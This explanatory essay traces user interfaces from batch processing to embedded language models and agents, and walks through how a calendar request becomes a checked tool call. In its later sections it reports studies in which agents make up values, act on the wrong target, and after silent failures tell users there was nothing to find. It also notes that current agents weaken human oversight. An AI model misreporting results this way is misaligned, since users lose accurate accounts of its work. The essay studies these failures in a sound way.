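# Embedding large language models across every software user interface: opportunities and risks

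## User interfaces before language models, and what the models add

A user interface is the part of a program that a person sees and operates, such as its windows, menus, buttons and text boxes. Since 2023, software companies have been adding large language models (LLMs) to user interfaces. An LLM is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text, code or commands one small piece at a time. Chat products such as ChatGPT offer the model on its own, while an embedded model works inside another program, such as a mail client or a spreadsheet, where it can read and often change the user's messages or figures.

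Supporters of embedding language models expect people to say what they want and leave the steps to the software. Critics reply that people will lose track of what the software is doing. Both positions predate the models by decades and grew out of the interfaces of the time.

### One task in three interfaces

Take a person who runs a small business and wants to find last month's invoices and move them to a folder for the accountant.

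From about 1945, people used computers through batch processing. *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, by the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen (2023), counts this as the first of three interface paradigms, with commands second and AI third. The user wrote out the whole job beforehand, usually on punched cards, handed the deck to a data centre and came back for the printout, often the next morning. Our business owner would have had to know how the machine stored its records and which instructions would pick out one month and copy it elsewhere. The owner would also have had to anticipate every odd case, because nobody could step in once the job was running. A mistake could mean an empty or meaningless printout and another day's wait.

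Around 1964 time-sharing let users type one command, look at the result and then decide on the next. On a Unix machine the job might come down to one line:

`mv invoice-2026-11-*.pdf accounts/november`

Here `mv` means "move" and the asterisk stands for any run of characters. The user has to know the command, the pattern, which folder they are working in and how the files are named. An invoice saved as scan0047.pdf is left behind without warning, because Unix normally prints a message only when a command fails. Worse, if only one file fits the pattern and the november folder doesn't exist yet, the command renames that invoice "november", also without warning. But a user who knows all this can move thousands of files with one line.

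The graphical interface, which has dominated since Apple launched the Macintosh in 1984, requires much less knowledge. The owner opens a folder, sorts it by date, selects the November files and drags them across. The owner can also see the stray scan in the list and double-click it to find out what it is. But the work takes effort, because every month the owner has to go separately to mail attachments, a downloads folder and a supplier's website to collect invoices. In 1996 Nielsen and his colleague Don Gentner complained that this style turns an executive into "an assembly line worker". Nielsen (2026) quotes the phrase with some satisfaction in *Predicting the AI Interface 30 Years Ago*, now that software can take over the repetition.

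### Direct manipulation

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave the graphical style its theory. He was already using the term "direct manipulation" in an abstract by Shneiderman (1981), in *Direct manipulation*, and in 1997 Shneiderman, in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, put it as three conditions:

1. The objects and actions that matter to the user stay visible all the time.
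2. The user points, drags or presses labelled buttons, and doesn't have to compose commands in a complex syntax.
3. Each operation is quick, small and reversible, and its effect on the object shows at once.

In *Direct Manipulation*, his longer paper of 1983, Shneiderman began his reasons by separating two kinds of knowledge that users have to remember. People know what it is to move a sentence or delete a file, and that knowledge is stable and carries over from one program to the next. They also have to know each program's syntax, which is arbitrary, so they learn it by rote and forget it unless they use it often. He was working with half a dozen text editors a week at the time, and "K" kept a file in one of them and killed it in another. Visible objects make software comprehensible by removing most of the need to remember syntax. The software is predictable because users start every action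 and see its result immediately, so they learn from each step what the next one will do. It is controllable because they can reverse a wrong step. His favourite comparison was with driving, since nobody would want to steer by typing LEFT 30 DEGREES and then entering a second command to find out where the car had gone.

The evidence was solid for text editing, where Shneiderman cites a finding that people took half as long with full-screen editors as with line-by-line editors. The evidence for his general claim was weaker. He based his account on conversations with enthusiasts about systems they already liked, though he also lists studies that count against it. In one series, people given a detailed flowchart of a program understood and repaired it no better than people given only the code. An icon can take as long to learn as a word, and an experienced user would rather see fifty file names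 than ten pictures.

### The 1997 debate

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab thought direct manipulation was reaching its limits. She proposed software agents, programs that learn a user's habits, act without being told to and keep working while the user does something else. She and Shneiderman debated the approaches at two conferences in early 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

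Maes began with what had changed since researchers invented the graphical style. Back then, users decided where to put every file on their computers. The web was vast, unstructured and different every day, and no one could lay it out on a screen. Users were now ordinary consumers, many of whom couldn't program a video recorder. They also had more to keep track of than they had attention for, and she said that people in every other area of life delegate when that happens. Kasbah, one of her group's agents, would sell a user's second-hand CD by asking $12 at first and negotiating for up to two months, going no lower than $9.

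Her best argument, I would say on the reader's behalf, answered the claim that better visual design would make agents unnecessary.

She told the audience that she wouldn't repair her car's engine even if the car came with a perfect interface for doing it, because she wanted someone else to do the job.

Shneiderman's best argument was that agents surprise their users. An agent that guesses wrong even occasionally forces users to stop, work out what happened and wonder what it will do next. Asking permission first avoids the surprise but breaks the user's concentration. He said that pilots and control-room operators switch off automatic systems they can't predict, sometimes just when those systems would help. He tied this to responsibility, arguing that people can answer for what they did only if they could see what they were doing. He also showed that a visible overview can reveal patterns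 nobody would have thought to program an agent to look for. On a plot of 4,700 juvenile justice cases, his team noticed some odd lines and suspected a bug, but the lines turned out to be drug arrests from one county on one day.

Maes and Shneiderman were closer than the billing of their debate suggested. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and wanted users to be able to bypass them. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting that software could adapt freely below the surface, as an engine computer does, so long as turning the key still started the car. When asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes replied that she worked on problems where a mistake does little harm, such as a badly chosen web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. So the disagreement came down to how much harm a wrong guess does and whether the user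 would notice it. In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft proposed a way to combine agents with direct manipulation.

Maes did not dispute Shneiderman's claim that natural language had failed as a way of operating software. Commercial experience supported the claim, since Lotus HAL, which took typed English requests for spreadsheets, had disappeared from the market, and so had its rivals for databases.

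### What a language model does

Those older products relied on rules and vocabularies written by hand. If a designer had foreseen that a user might type "show sales for March" but not "how did we do in March?", the program could handle only the first. Nielsen admits that he and Gentner shared the underlying assumption that computers could act sensibly only on information that people had first put into a fixed structure.

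In training, a language model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. A procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the actual next piece slightly more probable. This is repeated an enormous number of times. Further training favours replies that follow instructions well. When someone uses the model, it computes the probabilities for the next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

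To predict text well, a model must learn how people use words. "Invoice", "bill" and "what I owe the plumber" appear in similar contexts, and requests of all kinds appear near text that satisfies them. The model therefore doesn't rely on a list of permitted requests. It can continue a sentence that nobody has typed before, and the continuation can be a command, such as the `mv` line above. Users can word their requests freely, but the designer still decides what the model can read and which commands the program will carry out.

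The business owner can now type "put last month's invoices in the accountant's folder" without knowing any syntax or file names, and perhaps without knowing where the invoices are. But "last month's" might mean issued, received or due last month. Someone typing a command has to choose one of these meanings, and someone dragging files can at least see the dates. A model may reply with a question, or it may choose a meaning itself, in which case the owner may never learn that there was a choice. The owner now needs enough knowledge to check the result, rather than to specify the steps.

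This reopened the old argument between Shneiderman and Maes, whose positions have both shifted a little. Shneiderman (2026), in *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, now accepts a typed request as the starting point, but wants menus, check boxes and sliders beside it to remind users of what they could ask for. He notes that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about. His proposal is plausible, but it comes with a mock-up and no user test, even though he devoted his closing statement in 1997 to calling for such tests. Maes still believes in agents, but in a 2025 interview with the WIRED journalist Reece Rogers, in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, she called the engineers building them "extremely naive" about how people and computers interact, and worried that users trust the answers too much.

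Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents make human oversight difficult and that long use weakens the skills oversight depends on. In 1997, Shneiderman had complained that the organisers of an agents conference wouldn't put supervision on the programme.

Each side of the 1997 debate relied on an argument that no longer holds. Shneiderman can no longer cite the failure of natural language interfaces. Agents now send email, book travel and change working computer systems, so their defenders can't still argue that mistakes do little harm.

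### Control, predictability and error exposure

Three terms help distinguish the arguments. User control is the user's ability to start, direct, stop, reverse and refuse what the software does. Predictability is how well a user can tell in advance what the software will do in response to a given action. Error exposure is the number of wrong outputs a person encounters and does not catch in a given period.

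Direct manipulation tends to improve all three qualities at once, because a visible object shows what an action will do, what it did and how to reverse it. But an interface can be strong in one and weak in another. The `mv` command is highly predictable to an expert but gives poor control, because it has no undo. A model that files incoming invoices, with an undo button and an off switch, gives its owner decent control, but the owner can't be sure where it will file the next invoice.

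Error exposure differs from both because it depends on the person as well as the software. It is roughly the number of outputs, times the share that are wrong, times the share of those errors that the user misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone uses 200 outputs a month from a model, 2% are wrong and the user misses a quarter of the errors, so one error a month goes uncaught. A better model is wrong only 1% of the time, but the user comes to trust it, relies on it for 1,000 outputs a month and misses half the errors, so five go uncaught. A more accurate model can therefore leave a person with more uncaught mistakes. Users can't undo a mistake they haven't noticed, so a misfiled invoice can sit in the wrong folder until the accountant asks for it.

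## The argument that most software will contain a language model

People who say that most software will contain a language model are making one of three forecasts, which they often conflate. In the first, each program gets its own model, and our business owner asks the mail client to find the invoices and the file manager to sort them. In the second, one assistant works across all the programs, and the owner asks it once to go through the mail, the folders and the supplier's website. In the third, the owner describes a tool that collects each month's invoices, and a model writes it on the spot, so there is no program to buy.

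Evidence for one forecast can count against another. If a single assistant can operate everything, a model inside each program has less to do.

### The forecasters and what they sell

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made the first forecast in an interview at the company's developer conference in May 2023. Microsoft reported that he expected people would hardly remember, within a handful of years, software without a "copilot", the company's word for a built-in assistant. He thought users would make it "an expectation for how all software works". He expected outside developers to build most copilots, each for a job they understood well. They would pick a model, write a standing description of its role, give it a memory of the conversation and connect it to other services through plugins, which let a model look up a company's files or book a trip. Microsoft rented out the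 models and tools for this through Azure, its cloud computing business, which Scott recommended in the same interview.

At a computer graphics conference that August, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, predicted "a large language model on the front end of just about everything" (quoted in Chaudhary and Penn, 2024, *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*). He mentioned every application and every database, which sounds like Scott's forecast, but added that whenever people use a computer they will probably meet a model first, which sounds more like the second forecast. NVIDIA benefits either way, since it sells the chips. By the company's own account, Huang told the same audience "The more you buy, the more you save" and announced a new chip platform for running large models.

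Chaudhary and Penn suspect that the big technology companies have another motive. If people use the web through a company's model, that company becomes an intermediary for whatever they do there. A firm like Microsoft or Meta therefore has a reason to prefer the second forecast, provided that people use its own model.

Jakob Nielsen predicts how people will operate software, but leaves open where the model sits. In 2023 he called the new style "intent-based outcome specification", meaning that the user states the result and the computer works out the steps. He expected a hybrid that kept many graphical elements, and admitted to being "a GUI bigot". In *Intent by Discovery* (2026), he now expects people to deal with agents more than they click around in apps, which puts him closer to the second forecast. He expects the graphical interface to remain as a place for users to inspect and correct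 the work. Nielsen has spent his career advising companies on usability, a business that benefits from changes that require new usability measures.

The researcher Geoffrey Litt states the third forecast most clearly in his essay *Malleable software in the age of LLMs* (2023). He thought all computer users would soon be able to make small tools from scratch and describe changes they wanted in programs they already had. They might run custom scripts dozens of times a day, or have a whole graphical program made for one task. Businesses would build software they now buy. *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming*, an essay on Microsoft's research pages, calls a similar idea the "generative shift hypothesis".

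Litt had no product to sell in that essay, but he had worked on the idea for years. His earlier system, Wildcard, let people change a website through a spreadsheet, for example by re-sorting a news page and adding reading times. Users still had to write formulas, and someone had to write code to extract each site's data. Language models could now do both jobs. He also said he had no idea how fast any of this would happen.

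### Requests that nobody foresaw

Scott's forecast depends on four premises: that language models can handle requests the designers didn't foresee, that adding a model to software is cheap, that users will come to expect one, and that rivals will copy products that include one.

Litt explains the first with a manager who wants a sales forecast for next quarter. The manager can ask the company's analysts, who can answer almost any question but take hours and cost a lot. A dashboard is quick and cheap, but it supports only some questions, and requests to its developers for more usually go unmet. A model could provide much of the analysts' flexibility for a fraction of their price.

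In 2023 this was still mostly a promise. Litt asked GPT-4 for a simple video editor and got about 90% of one, though dragging and resizing didn't quite work. Models have improved a great deal since. In September 2026 the journalist Casey Newton tried OpenAI's new agent, Dots. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that it helped him complete an insurance broker's form by finding his lease, looking things up on city websites and checking budget documents. It also turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule. Newton's test was brief, but the premise is about what is possible, and presumably no designer planned a feature for that insurance form.

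So the premise holds for understanding requests, but carrying them out still depends on what the designer lets the model access. For example, an agent can't find a lease if it can't open the folder containing it.

### Cheap to build, expensive to run

Scott's claim that adding a model takes little effort was about development. Older machine learning required a developer to collect data and choose, train, test and deploy a model. With a large language model, most of that work is already done. This part of the argument is sound, and it helps explain why so many products gained an assistant so quickly.

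The argument is weakest on running costs. A menu command costs the software's maker almost nothing each time someone uses it, but every request to a model uses computing power, and an agent may call the model many times for one task. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Grok Bot is growing fast* that Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's SpaceX, had 800,000 paid weekly users by November 2026, and that Musk called its costs "unsustainably high" compared with its revenue. The same day, Forlini (2026) asked in *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* whether computing costs would end personal agents altogether. OpenAI had told her that Dots were also "compute-heavy".

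A month later, on December 2, OpenAI extended Dots to its $20 plan, having previously offered them only to people paying $100 a month or more. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports the company's explanation that its models had become more efficient and that Dots now pass many tasks to cheaper ones. By OpenAI's measure, its GPT-6.2 Sol model costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks.

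But cheaper models don't guarantee a smaller bill. Ferreira (2026), in *The enduring paradox of the AI economy*, connects this paradox with "token amplification". (Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and suppliers usually charge by the token.) If each step of a task falls to a seventh of its old price, but an agent takes ten steps where a chatbot took one, the task costs about 40% more than before.

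Suppliers have started to pass these costs on. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft was about to turn on usage-based billing by default for some services under its Copilot licences for businesses. Customers who pay by the task, unlike those using a menu, have a reason to ask whether each use was worth the money. Small jobs may avoid this problem because a modest model can run on the user's own machine. In 2023, the head of Windows said that 200 million PCs could already run some models, according to Axios' *Generative AI is also a revolution for computer interfaces*. I therefore think the premise is true for a button that summarises an email but doubtful for an agent that spends an hour on someone's taxes.

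### Imitation and use

Companies copy their rivals. Axios predicted in 2023 that chat windows would become widespread, and recalled that organisations had once felt obliged to make an app even for a single conference. In autumn 2026, personal agents from Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and the startup Instinct were competing for users.

This is the best supported of the four premises, but it weakens the case for the third. If companies add a model because their rivals did, the number of programs with one is weak evidence that people want it.

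There seems to be no public count of programs that ship with a model. The available figures cover customers and accounts, and they measure quite different things. The figures in the table come from Osmonbekov, Millward, MediaPost's *Microsoft Cloud Services Surpass $100B* (2026) and CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

| Product | Figure | What it counts | Source |
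| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot in Microsoft Office | 20 million, July 2026 | Paid users, either in total or added in one quarter (the wording is unclear) | MediaPost |
| Copilot with usage-based billing | Up more than 75% in the quarter to September 2026 | Customers actively spending credits, with no total given | Millward |
| Meta's Muse | More than 10 million by October 21, 2026 | Accounts that people in the US and Canada have set up | CNA |
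| Grok Bot | 800,000, November 2026 | Paid weekly users | Osmonbekov |

Only the billing and Grok Bot figures come close to measuring use. An employer can pay for a Copilot licence that an employee never touches, and someone can set up a free Muse account, try it twice and stop using it. Availability is even weaker evidence of use. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that Dots are on by default for companies with its Enterprise plan, so many employees now have an agent they never asked for.

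None of these numbers is evidence that users expect a model in every program. Muse is probably the best evidence of demand, because people had to seek it out, but it is a separate assistant rather than a feature of another program. Microsoft has also removed Copilot buttons from some of its own programs, which it would be less likely to do if users generally expected them.

### The case against chat

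Some of the sharpest criticism has come from people who build software with these models. Austin Henley's *Natural language is the lazy user interface* (2023) appeared two months after ChatGPT, when companies were already adding text boxes to their products. Henley objected that a text box leaves all the work to the user, who has to decide what to ask, when to ask it and how to phrase it, then make sense of the reply and start again. People often don't know what they don't know, and a good interface lets them explore and nudges them along.

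In *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future*, the designer and developer Amelia Wattenberger makes the same complaint by comparing chat boxes with gloves. She points out that anyone can see what gloves are for, and that metal mesh and rubber protect against different things, but a chat box looks just like a search box or a credit card field. When she asks ChatGPT to improve a paragraph of *Walden*, and then to rewrite the result in more active language, she gets a complete new paragraph each time and has to scroll back and forth, line by line, to find out what changed.

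Chat also strains the user's working memory. Linus Lee observed in 2022 that a travel site keeps the outbound flight on the screen while the user looks for a return. In a conversation the flight scrolls away, and the user has to remember it or ask again. Lee thought chat works well for asking about the weather or sending a message, but poorly for planning or editing. Chat also depends on writing skill. Nielsen estimates from reading and writing tests that about half the population of rich countries can't describe a problem well enough to get good results from a chatbot, but he cites no trial in which such people used one.

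Better models don't remove these difficulties. Litt discusses a demonstration in which an OpenAI executive asked ChatGPT to trim the first five seconds from a video. It worked, but a phone already lets people drag the end of the clip and watch the result, which works better than typing "actually trim just 4.8 seconds please". Litt says chat will never feel like driving a car, however good the bot gets. Shneiderman had used the same comparison against typed commands forty years earlier.

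These criticisms apply much more to text boxes than to models inside programs, and most of the critics say so themselves. Henley wanted applications to pass relevant context to a model behind the scenes, so that the toolbar could adapt to the task or the user could point at part of the screen and ask for an explanation. Wattenberger's team built a documentation assistant with sliders, because a beginner and an expert need different answers. Haskell for All's *Chat is the least interesting interface to LLMs* (2026) makes the point most directly. It calls prose "a pretty crappy user interface" and lists what people tend to prefer, such as date pickers, sliders and tables. But models can accept structured input, produce structured output and even create the controls, so the fault lies with designers who stop at the text box.

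Litt's own answer has two loops. In the fast loop, people directly edit things they can see, such as a number in a spreadsheet. In the slow loop, they ask a model to change the tool when it can't do what they need. Spreadsheet users already do something like this with a knowledgeable colleague. Litt cites a 1990 study by Bonnie Nardi and James Miller that describes Betty, a finance chief who builds her own spreadsheets, and Buzz, who adds the harder formulas when she gets stuck. By 2025 Litt was also asking for fewer copilots and more head-up displays (HUDs). His example, as Willison (2025) relates, was the spellchecker, which underlines a misspelled word in place, without a conversation.

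This also limits Litt's forecast. If he is right, people will still want programs with stable, visible controls, and models will mostly alter those programs or fill the gaps between them.

One of Wattenberger's objections does apply to embedded models. She describes a "no man's land" in which software does most of the work and the person still has to make decisions but no longer controls the outcome. She noticed this when she kept pressing Tab to accept suggestions and then didn't much like what she had made. Tab completion involves no chat, and better sliders wouldn't solve the problem.

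### Agents that work across accounts

The best evidence for the second forecast came in September 2026. Meta launched Muse on September 8 for adults in the United States. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, reports that people message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and that it can send an email, book travel or work for months on something like an exercise plan. It runs on its own computer in Meta's data centres, with its own browser, and Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* that it works across the apps people use every day. Three weeks later, OpenAI launched Dots, which work inside ChatGPT and can browse, send email and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that they can now also sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords.

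Signing in matters a great deal for the argument because an agent that can open a browser and log in as the user may need nothing from a program's developer, whereas Scott's copilots needed each developer to build something. The agent can therefore reach programs that contain no model. The two ideas overlapped even in 2023, when *The man who put Microsoft in the AI lead* (Albergotti, 2023) described plugins that would link Scott's copilots and could book flights or order meals. The two ideas now compete, because if Muse can get the invoices out of the accounting package, the owner may not care whether the package has an assistant too.

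These agents also avoid Henley's main complaint about chat, which was that users have to think of asking. In OpenAI's example, a Dot notices, unprompted, that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Lee's complaint still applies, though, because someone planning a trip with an agent by text message has the same trouble keeping track of the flights.

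Still, Huang predicted that people would probably encounter a model first whenever they used a computer, and Dots and Muse are far from fulfilling that prediction. Their makers advertise them for errands and projects, and no published figure shows how often people turn to an agent before opening a program. The agents also don't replace programs. They use the same websites and mailboxes as their users, which is, if anything, evidence against the third forecast.

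The financial interests behind the two forecasts fit Chaudhary and Penn's suspicion rather well. Muse is free, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, plans to pay for it by taking a cut of transactions, which works only if people shop through Muse instead of going straight to the shop. Microsoft already sells programs that people open every day, such as word processors and spreadsheets, so it has good reason to hope that the first forecast beats the second. *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (Millward, 2026) reports that in July 2026 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, promoted the company's own products as the best place to use any model, whoever made it.

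## How a request travels from the user's words to the program's action

A request goes through much the same stages whether the model is built into one program or works across many. The model only reads and writes text. Ordinary program code collects the text it reads and carries out the commands it writes.

Suppose our business owner has a program that combines mail and a calendar. On Tuesday, December 8, the owner types "move my meeting with Ana to after the budget review". The calendar shows a half-hour meeting with Ana Ruiz, the accountant, on Wednesday at 11:00 and a meeting with Ana Lim, a supplier, on Thursday at 10:00. The budget review runs from 14:00 to 15:00 on Thursday. The owner means the accountant, having just read an email from her.

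### Gathering context

The model can use only the calendar information that the program puts into its context. The context includes at least the user's typed words, the date and the time zone. The program may also add the email on the screen, the week's events and some contacts, but adding everything would be impractical because longer prompts cost more and take longer to process.

Apple's *Code-along*, a walkthrough from the company's 2026 developer conference, shows how to make a sample calendar app work with the Siri assistant. The developer adds two short pieces of code that identify the events on screen to the system, so that "this event" refers to the one in view. The app must also copy its events into the system's search index and update the index after every change. Without these updates, Siri may use outdated event times.

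Early attempts had much less room for input. In *Enabling Conversational Interaction with Mobile UI using Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and Li (2023) planned for models that accepted only about 2,000 tokens. They converted each Android screen into simplified web-page code and kept four properties of each element, such as its type and visible text.

The obvious failure at this stage is missing context. If the budget review is on a colleague's shared calendar that the program never loaded, the model won't have the meeting's end time. It should search for the time or get it from the user, but it may make one up. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) logged models' multi-step tool calls and found that their most frequent failure was using a value that no earlier step had supplied. Ordinary code can detect that a calendar failed to load, but not that the developers forgot to include one.

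### Building the prompt

The program then assembles one long text from its standing instructions, the context, the owner's words and a description of each available tool. A tool is a function in ordinary code that the model may ask the program to run. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, a definition includes a name, a plain-language description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the values the tool accepts. Our program might offer `find_events` and `update_event`.

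Mundane mistakes in building the prompt can ruin every later step. Without today's date, the model can't determine which Thursday the owner means, and it can easily mix up two tools with similar descriptions. Code can check that the date is present and that the prompt isn't too long, but it can't detect a misleading description. The prompt also mixes the owner's words with emails from strangers, which makes prompt injection possible.

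### The reply

The model can reply with text for the owner or with a tool call. By default, Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains, Claude calls a tool when the request fits the tool's description and the answer isn't already in the context. Here the first reply would probably be a call to `find_events`. The program runs the search, adds the results to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The second reply might be:

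```json
{
  "name": "update_event",
  "arguments": {
    "event_id": "evt_4821",
    "start": "2026-12-10T15:00:00+01:00",
    "end": "2026-12-10T15:30:00+01:00"
  }
}
```

The `name` field selects the tool, and `arguments` holds the values for it. The `event_id` is the calendar's label for the meeting with Ana Ruiz, which the model copied from the search results. `start` and `end` give the new date and time, and `+01:00` means one hour ahead of universal time. The calendar hasn't changed yet, because this is only text.

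The program must also distinguish between a field that is missing from the call and one that is present but empty. If the meeting repeats every week, a call without a `recurrence` field should leave the repetition unchanged, while a call with an empty one should end it. According to Apple's walkthrough, a simple test for "no value" can't tell these apart. A program that relies on that test could therefore cancel a weekly series when the user only wanted to move it.

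The model may also fill gaps in the request. Anthropic warns that if a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, its Sonnet models in particular may guess one, such as New York, while its Opus models are much more likely to ask. The owner's request also has a gap, because "after" could mean 15:00 sharp, 15:15 or Friday morning. People rarely specify the timing as carefully as in this request from *ASPERA* (2025), a simulated environment for testing assistants: moved meetings should start "as soon as possible after the end of existing events".

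### What ordinary code can check

The program first checks that the model's call has the right format. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that enforces the tool's schema as the model writes, so a booking tool that needs a number always receives 2 rather than "two". Without such a setting, the program can check the finished call and reject it if it breaks the schema.

The program can then look up whether event 4821 exists and whether the owner may edit it, and check that the new end comes after the new start. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that gave an email tool the names of two attendees instead of their addresses. The tool returned "Invalid email address", and the agent looked up the addresses and sent the message again.

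Good error messages make this kind of recovery possible. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification for a standard described below, therefore separates errors a model can often correct, such as a departure date in the past, from those it rarely can, such as a malformed request or a call to a tool that doesn't exist. Programs should pass the first kind back to the model.

Suppose the model had picked Ana Lim's meeting instead. The call would contain a different event number but still pass all of these checks. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, tested for this error using 60 tasks with email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers. Across five models, no run used the wrong tool, but when the agent went straight to action, 24–26% of runs acted on the wrong person, document or other target.

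Methods that had to identify the target first, and could stop to ask, removed these errors but completed fewer tasks directly. The two researchers chose tasks with targets that are easy to confuse, so the one-quarter figure doesn't estimate how often these errors happen in an ordinary office. Their test is better evidence that checking for the right tool isn't enough.

Code can still help by counting the records that match "Ana". *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) proposes a rule for company databases that would work here too. If exactly one record that the user is allowed to see matches the name, the program goes ahead. If several match, it pauses, lists them and continues with the one the user picks. The program should do this check before it makes the change because, as *Time and Space* (2026) points out, a wrong link looks just like a right one once the software has stored it.

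Code can detect only some wrong times. It can flag 14:30 as a clash with the review, although people sometimes double-book on purpose. It would not flag 15:00 on Friday, which is also after the review.

### Execution and what the user sees

If the call passes, the program runs it, ideally with the same function it uses when someone drags the meeting. Apple's sample app converts the values into the form its database needs, calls its usual update function and returns the changed event. Many calendars would also email Ana a new invitation, and dragging the meeting back wouldn't unsend the email.

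Code catches a failure at this stage if the service reports it, but some services don't. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent deliberately altered requests to live services from 27 vendors. A search for people with the rank "vp" at companies of a certain size found 28,417, while the same search for "vice_president" found none and gave no error. When a schema stated the limits on a value in machine-readable form, breaking them produced an error in all 111 cases. When only the prose description stated the limits, 44 of 61 altered values failed without an error.

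The researchers have ties to Monid, the company whose gateway carried the requests, and Monid's own checker raised 110 of the 111 errors. So the first figure mostly confirms that a checker enforces the rules it has. The second figure is more worrying. In 94 runs where a model ended up with an empty result, it retried with another value in only 11 and never recovered. In 41% of the 94, the model's reply was that there was nothing to find. Our owner would get a confident reply that there is no meeting with Ana. The repair, at least, was simple. Listing the allowed values in the schema cut failures for the worst field from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89.

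After running the call, the program sends the result to the model, which writes something like "Your meeting with Ana is now on Thursday at 15:00". The message would read the same if the model had moved a meeting with the wrong Ana. Siri also shows a card, which the system builds from the event the app returned. A card with the full name and the old and new times gives the user a decent chance of noticing the mistake.

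### Five ways to embed a model

The owner's request would suit a side panel, but programs embed models in other ways too.

| Form | Who starts it | What it reads | What it can change | How visible it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side panel | The user, by typing a request | The conversation and usually the open document or mailbox | Whatever its tools allow | Plainly visible beside the work |
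| Inline suggestion | The program, while the user types | Text near the cursor | Nothing until the user accepts | Visible, but easy to accept unread |
| Spreadsheet formula | The user at first, then the spreadsheet whenever the inputs change | The cells that the formula names | Its own cell and any that depend on it | The result looks like any other value |
| Background summary or sorting | The program, for example when mail arrives | Every incoming message | Labels, folders and the order of the inbox | Often only the result shows |
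| Agent that operates the screen | The user sets a goal and the agent chooses the steps | Screenshots or the contents of web pages | Almost anything the user could | Visible only while someone watches |

A form with little power can still matter a great deal. A formula changes one cell, but the owner may copy it down 5,000 rows and base a tax return on the total. Background sorting reads messages from anyone who has the owner's address, and the owner may not think of it as using a model.

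*Leveraging Large Language Models for Realizing Truly Intelligent User Interfaces* (Oelen and Auer, 2024) offers 22 guidelines for adding a model to an existing interface. Under these guidelines, suggestions should appear on demand, users should be able to hide them or switch them off, and every task should remain possible without them. Six experienced users of a research website rated the guidelines, too few to settle their order of importance. The "on demand" rule would exclude background sorting and most inline suggestions, which are useful mainly because users don't have to ask for them.

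The screen-operating agent has the widest reach but benefits least from ordinary checks. Anthropic supplies tools for taking screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard, so a tool call may be just a click at a certain position. Code can confirm that the position is on the screen, but the coordinates don't show whether the button there saves the meeting or deletes it, whereas a call to `update_event` shows its purpose in its name. The current version of Anthropic's *Strict tool use* says that the company's toolsets for operating computers and browsers don't accept the strict setting. The agent's maker can add other safeguards.

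### Standards that connect programs to models

Without a shared standard, developers have to invent their own way of describing a program to a model. In *Large Language User Interfaces*, Wasti, Neshati and Pu (2024) wrote a text description of each control and the values it needed for a weather app, a sign-up form and a calculator, which are small enough to make this manageable.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a company describe its tools once for any assistant that supports the standard. *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026), from AAIF, the Linux Foundation project that hosts the protocol, says MCP began as a practical way to connect AI applications to tools, data and services. To use a calendar, for example, the assistant's program sends a `tools/list` request to a server that the calendar company runs. The server returns names, descriptions and schemas like those above, and the program puts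 them in the prompt. When the model writes a call, the program sends it to the server as a `tools/call` request.

The July 28, 2026 version of the protocol changed how these messages travel. Previously, the program had to open a session, and its later requests had to reach the same copy of the server. Each request now carries everything the server needs, so any copy can answer it. A server may still ask the user a question, but only while it is handling a request. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the example "Delete 3 files?" After the user answers, the program repeats the original call with the answer attached.

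The specification requires servers to validate all inputs and control access, but it only recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. An assistant can therefore follow the standard without ever asking its user for approval.

Apple's *App Intents* describes a more controlled approach, in which developers declare what their app can do and what kinds of data it holds, such as events or songs. Apple also defines standard actions for common kinds of app. Apple's *Calendar* lists three, for creating, deleting and updating an event, and gives "Move the meeting to tomorrow" as an example of an update. Siri interprets the words, asks which event the user means if several match, and passes the values the action needs to the app. The app needs no language model of its own, which fits the forecast of one assistant across all programs. However, this approach requires the developer's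 cooperation, while an agent that operates the screen does not.

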